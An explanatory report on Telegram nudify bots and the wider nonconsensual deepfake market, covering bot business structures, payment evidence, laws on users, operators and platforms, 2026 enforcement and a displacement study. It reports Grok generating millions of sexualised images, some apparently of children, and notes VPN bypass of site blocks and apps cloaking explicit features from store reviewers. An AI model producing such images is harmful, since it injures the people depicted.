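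The bot is mainly an interface for customers. The owner's server can hold the software and the record of each customer's tokens, while a different company may make the images. Some owners may have no image model of their own and instead collect payment on Telegram, then forward the photo to a larger service through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Jarvis considers this arrangement plausible but doesn't claim that every bot uses it.

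Customers can find the replacement through backup websites, some of which appeared to direct visitors to a new bot when the old one was gone. Referral rewards also help, and some users advertised for the owner by posting long lists of referral links in public. Many of the backup websites were unavailable from the UK, though their Telegram bots still worked there. A VPN, which routes a connection through another country, got around the block every time Jarvis tried it.

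A bot's payments provide more evidence about who runs it than its name does. Telegram requires bots to sell digital goods in Stars, its in-app currency, so it could check whether payments to several bots go to the same recipient. Some nudify bots also advertise cryptocurrency or outside payment pages. Wallet addresses, invoice wording and refund policies can also connect bots that appear unrelated.

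Jarvis spent two weeks reading public menus, payment prompts, referral messages and linked websites, as well as older posts about bots that had since been removed. Because he uploaded no photos, he couldn't see where a photo went after a user sent it. The identical menus he saw could come from copied code rather than a shared supplier, since he found a public example that someone with little skill could use to build a bot. He describes recurring behaviour but doesn't estimate what share of bots have a backup site or an outside supplier.

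### Companies that could cut off support

If the business is spread over many services, other companies besides Telegram can disrupt it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies involved into 11 categories. Training datasets, AI models and interfaces such as nudify apps are used to create the images, and distribution channels spread them. Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find the tools. Developer platforms and "critical service providers" such as web hosts keep the tools running, and payment processors collect the money. The examples below come from that paper.

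| Who could act | Connection to nudify tools | Action so far |
|---|---|---|
| Payment firms | Sellers show the firms' logos on their sites | 47 US state attorneys general asked them in 2025 to cut sellers off |
| App stores | 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could undress women in photos | Both companies removed dozens after press coverage |
| Search engines | Searches such as "undress app" led to nudify tools within the first 20 results | 47 attorneys general asked for blocks and warnings |
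| Hosts and sign-in services | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify websites, and 53 used Google's sign-in | One provider's withdrawal closed MrDeepfakes in May 2025 |
| Model platforms | They hosted almost 35,000 "deepfake" model variants, most of them sexual | Civitai banned models of real people, and users copied over 5,000 to Hugging Face |

The figures for web hosts are the most promising, because two companies could together disrupt nearly three-quarters of the websites in that sample. Nobody has published a similar audit of the servers behind Telegram bots. A bot that sells in Stars or cryptocurrency may depend less on card companies than a website does.

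Medeiros and Butler treat Civitai's ban as proof that hosts can act effectively. But the 5,000 copied models show that a rule on one platform can move files to another, the same displacement that follows a bot's removal. The map shows which companies are involved, but not whose withdrawal would reduce use the most. Ding and colleagues note that they know of no study of even the link between AI models and nudify apps, because the apps don't disclose which model they use.

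### Laws that bind the user

Many laws on NCII were written for images that someone posts, so they may miss a picture that a bot returns to one user.

According to Jarvis, the UK makes it a crime to create or request a nonconsensual intimate deepfake of an adult. A man who uploads a colleague's photo to a bot therefore commits an offence even if he keeps the result to himself, though this is difficult to detect.

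In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 prohibits distributing intimate images without consent, whether real or computer-generated. It does not prohibit a user from having such an image made. Some state laws go further. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that the vast majority target individuals who create, solicit or spread such images.

B.T. reported that Digitalt Ansvar had complained to Telegram that the 36 bots it found broke Danish criminal law. The evidence for Denmark is this complaint, not a court ruling, and it is unclear whether a Danish court would agree if a bot publishes nothing. The question has mattered less since December 2026, when an EU ban on the tools themselves began to apply in Denmark too.

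### Laws that bind the operator

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent to the image being made. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. It applies whether or not the image is published, so it covers a bot that sends its pictures only to the user who asked for them.

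A supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such images, and a nudify bot's own advertising would be strong evidence of that intent. A supplier also breaks it if the images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without much technical work and the supplier has no adequate safeguards. This second condition covers general-purpose tools. Under the regulation's preamble, suppliers of systems intended for intimate images should also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A line in the terms of use, like those WIRED saw on some bots in 2024, would hardly meet that standard.

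The ban covers use only by a "deployer" who sets out to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so their use probably remains a matter for national criminal law.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, created a criminal offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a nudification tool, according to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. The offence covers tools that "facilitate" the making of an image as well as those that make it, so it may apply to a bot owner who only forwards photos to another company. It doesn't require publication, but it might not cover a fraudulent bot that can't produce anything.

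It is unclear whether prosecutors can use this offence yet. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks some provisions as "prospective", meaning that they have never come into force or are awaiting a date for a change.

Few American laws address operators. Only five of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read explicitly target technology companies, and two of those concern platforms that display images. Tennessee's law covers software designed to make the material, whereas Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider of a tool used to make it if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a broader law against nudification technology. It bars the owner of a website, program "or other service" from nudifying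 images or letting users do so, and a Telegram bot would seem to qualify.

Medeiros and Butler object that existing laws overlook the tools and the people who supply them. This is a fair criticism of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the EU ban and the new British offence directly target tools. The objection still applies to people who share the components or teach others to build such tools.

### Laws that bind the platform

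The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires public platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. This duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The UK's new Act sets the same deadline and requires companies to stop the image from being uploaded again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). In September, the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

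These duties help a woman whose picture is circulating in a Telegram channel, but they do little about the bot that made it. If the picture exists only in a chat between the bot and one user, she probably doesn't know about it and so can't report it. Even if a picture is removed, the bot can still make another.

The EU ban applies to those who supply or use an AI system. Telegram supplies the account, the search function and the payment system, while someone else supplies the AI. To act against Telegram, a regulator would have to argue that hosting the bot counts as putting it on the market, or rely on the EU's separate rules for online platforms.

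### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the afternoon it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which checked the sites for Green members of the European Parliament, put their combined traffic in October at more than 38 million visits, including over 6 million from the EU. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who had previously been a target of deepfakes.

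A check on the first day can't show whether the ban will work, although owners had over four months' notice after the regulation was published in July. The European Commission had sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of nudify tools. NewsIreland.EU doesn't list Telegram among the recipients.

Operators have faced lawsuits in the United States. Ding and colleagues mention local cases against nudify apps, and in November 2025 Indicator quoted Shane Vogt, the lawyer for a teenage plaintiff, as saying that such services "shouldn't be operating". The owner of a Telegram bot can be hard to sue, though, because they may be anonymous and live in another country.

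Telegram itself appears to have received no fine or conviction over nudify bots. The French charges against Durov concern crime on the app in general. South Korea's preliminary police inquiry of September 2024 was more relevant because it concerned sexual deepfakes, but its outcome is unclear. In July 2026 Australia's regulator said that Telegram had breached online safety law, according to Digital Journal's *Australian regulator says Telegram breached online safety law* (2026). The breach may have been unrelated to nudify bots, so the regulator's statement can't count as enforcement over them.

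### What happened after a law passed and a large site closed

Two events in spring 2025 made it possible to test whether legal pressure reduces this activity. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened on 4chan and two other forums they chose not to name.

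The researchers used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without the event, because a before-and-after comparison doesn't account for a forum that was growing anyway. For each forum, they calculated a weighted average of weekly activity in sections for other kinds of pornography, choosing the weights so that the average closely followed activity in the deepfake section before 28 April. Any gap between the two after that date is the estimated effect. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as though the law had been aimed at that section, to see whether equally large gaps appeared by chance.

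Activity didn't fall. The deepfake section of the first unnamed forum averaged 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and 111 more contributors who were new or had been inactive for two months. On the second, posts tagged "AI-generated" exceeded the estimate by 103 a week, while posts tagged "Fakes" or "Celebrities" showed no significant change. The 4chan board for adult requests received about 3,300 extra posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for synthetic sexual images of real people, most of them apparently private individuals.

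The 4chan result is the least certain. The comparison included only ten sections, so even the largest gap of the ten could arise by chance one time in ten. The whole site was also offline from 14 to 25 April. On the first unnamed forum, activity began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to a British compliance deadline on 16 March.

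They interpret the increases mainly as displacement. Some MrDeepfakes users surely moved, but the increases are too large for that to be the whole explanation. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and the increase on the first forum alone was more than five times that. Better and more popular AI tools could also have produced these results. They would have increased activity in the deepfake sections but not in the other pornography used for comparison, and the method would have attributed the difference to the law and the closure.

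The study is therefore good evidence that a new law and the loss of a major site didn't visibly suppress activity elsewhere, and weaker evidence that they increased it. It doesn't show what active enforcement would do, because there was hardly any to observe. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on the three forums. Their data end on 30 September 2025, more than seven months before the Act's 48-hour removal duty began, so they measured the reaction to its announcement. People who request images on a forum may also react differently from customers of a bot, who can act in private.

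### The market beyond Telegram

Action against Telegram alone would leave a large market untouched. In July 2025 Indicator estimated that nudify services might be worth up to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues misquote this estimate as "over $36 million". They also cite the Tech Transparency Project's finding that nudify-capable apps in Apple's and Google's stores had earned $117 million. The two figures may be compatible, since the second isn't annual and may include income from the apps' other features.

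General-purpose AI can produce sexualised images on a much larger scale. In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit any posted picture with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the next 11 days. The estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced, of which an AI classifier marked 65% as sexualised. About 23,000 of the 3 million appeared to show children, an estimate based on 101 images in the sample.

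The 3 million images include people in underwear or swimwear, so the figure can't be compared with a count of nudified photos. The researchers didn't see the prompts or the original pictures, so they couldn't tell how many images were made without consent or how many showed real people. Many of the images might be legal under the new EU ban, which doesn't cover partial nudity if the intimate parts stay hidden. Even if only one in ten was a nonconsensual picture of a real woman, a single product would have generated 300,000 such pictures in 11 days.

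Specialised sellers have learned to get their apps past app store reviewers. In November 2026 WIRED reported on more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as pet portrait makers, language courses or fitness services. According to *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026), each app contacted a remote server when someone installed it and sent the user's language, an identifier and the source of the referral. The server then determined whether the app showed harmless features or explicit ones. A reviewer at Apple or Google could see a pet portrait app, while a customer who had come from a deepfake advertisement on Facebook or Instagram might see the explicit features.

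Paul Bouchaud, a lead researcher at AI Forensics, attributed the network to one operator with "hundreds of disposable apps and domains". CIR suspects a similar structure behind some Telegram bots, with one business running many bots. Apple removed 19 apps after it received the details, and Google had already removed most of those in its store. Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts. According to Patel, similar apps and advertisements were still appearing as WIRED finished its work.

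### The influence of WIRED's 2024 count

WIRED's 2024 article remains a standard reference for the size of the Telegram market. Jarvis begins his discussion of scale with its figures but doesn't repeat the count, so his study can't show whether use has grown or fallen since.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classifies the story as an "incident", meaning that harm had occurred, rather than a "hazard". The OECD warns readers on the page not to treat its contents as the organisation's official view, and the entry doesn't mention any government response.

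There is no good evidence that the article changed a law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recount that the US Congress had considered bills on intimate images in 2023 and 2024, so the effort behind the TAKE IT DOWN Act was not a response to WIRED. The EU regulation's explanation of the ban refers to "nudification" applications but does not mention WIRED or Telegram. Medeiros and Butler attribute recent laws largely to cases involving public figures and to incidents such as the misuse of Grok. Legislators seldom credit a magazine, and campaigners may well have shown them the 4 million figure, but nobody has documented a case in which it persuaded them.
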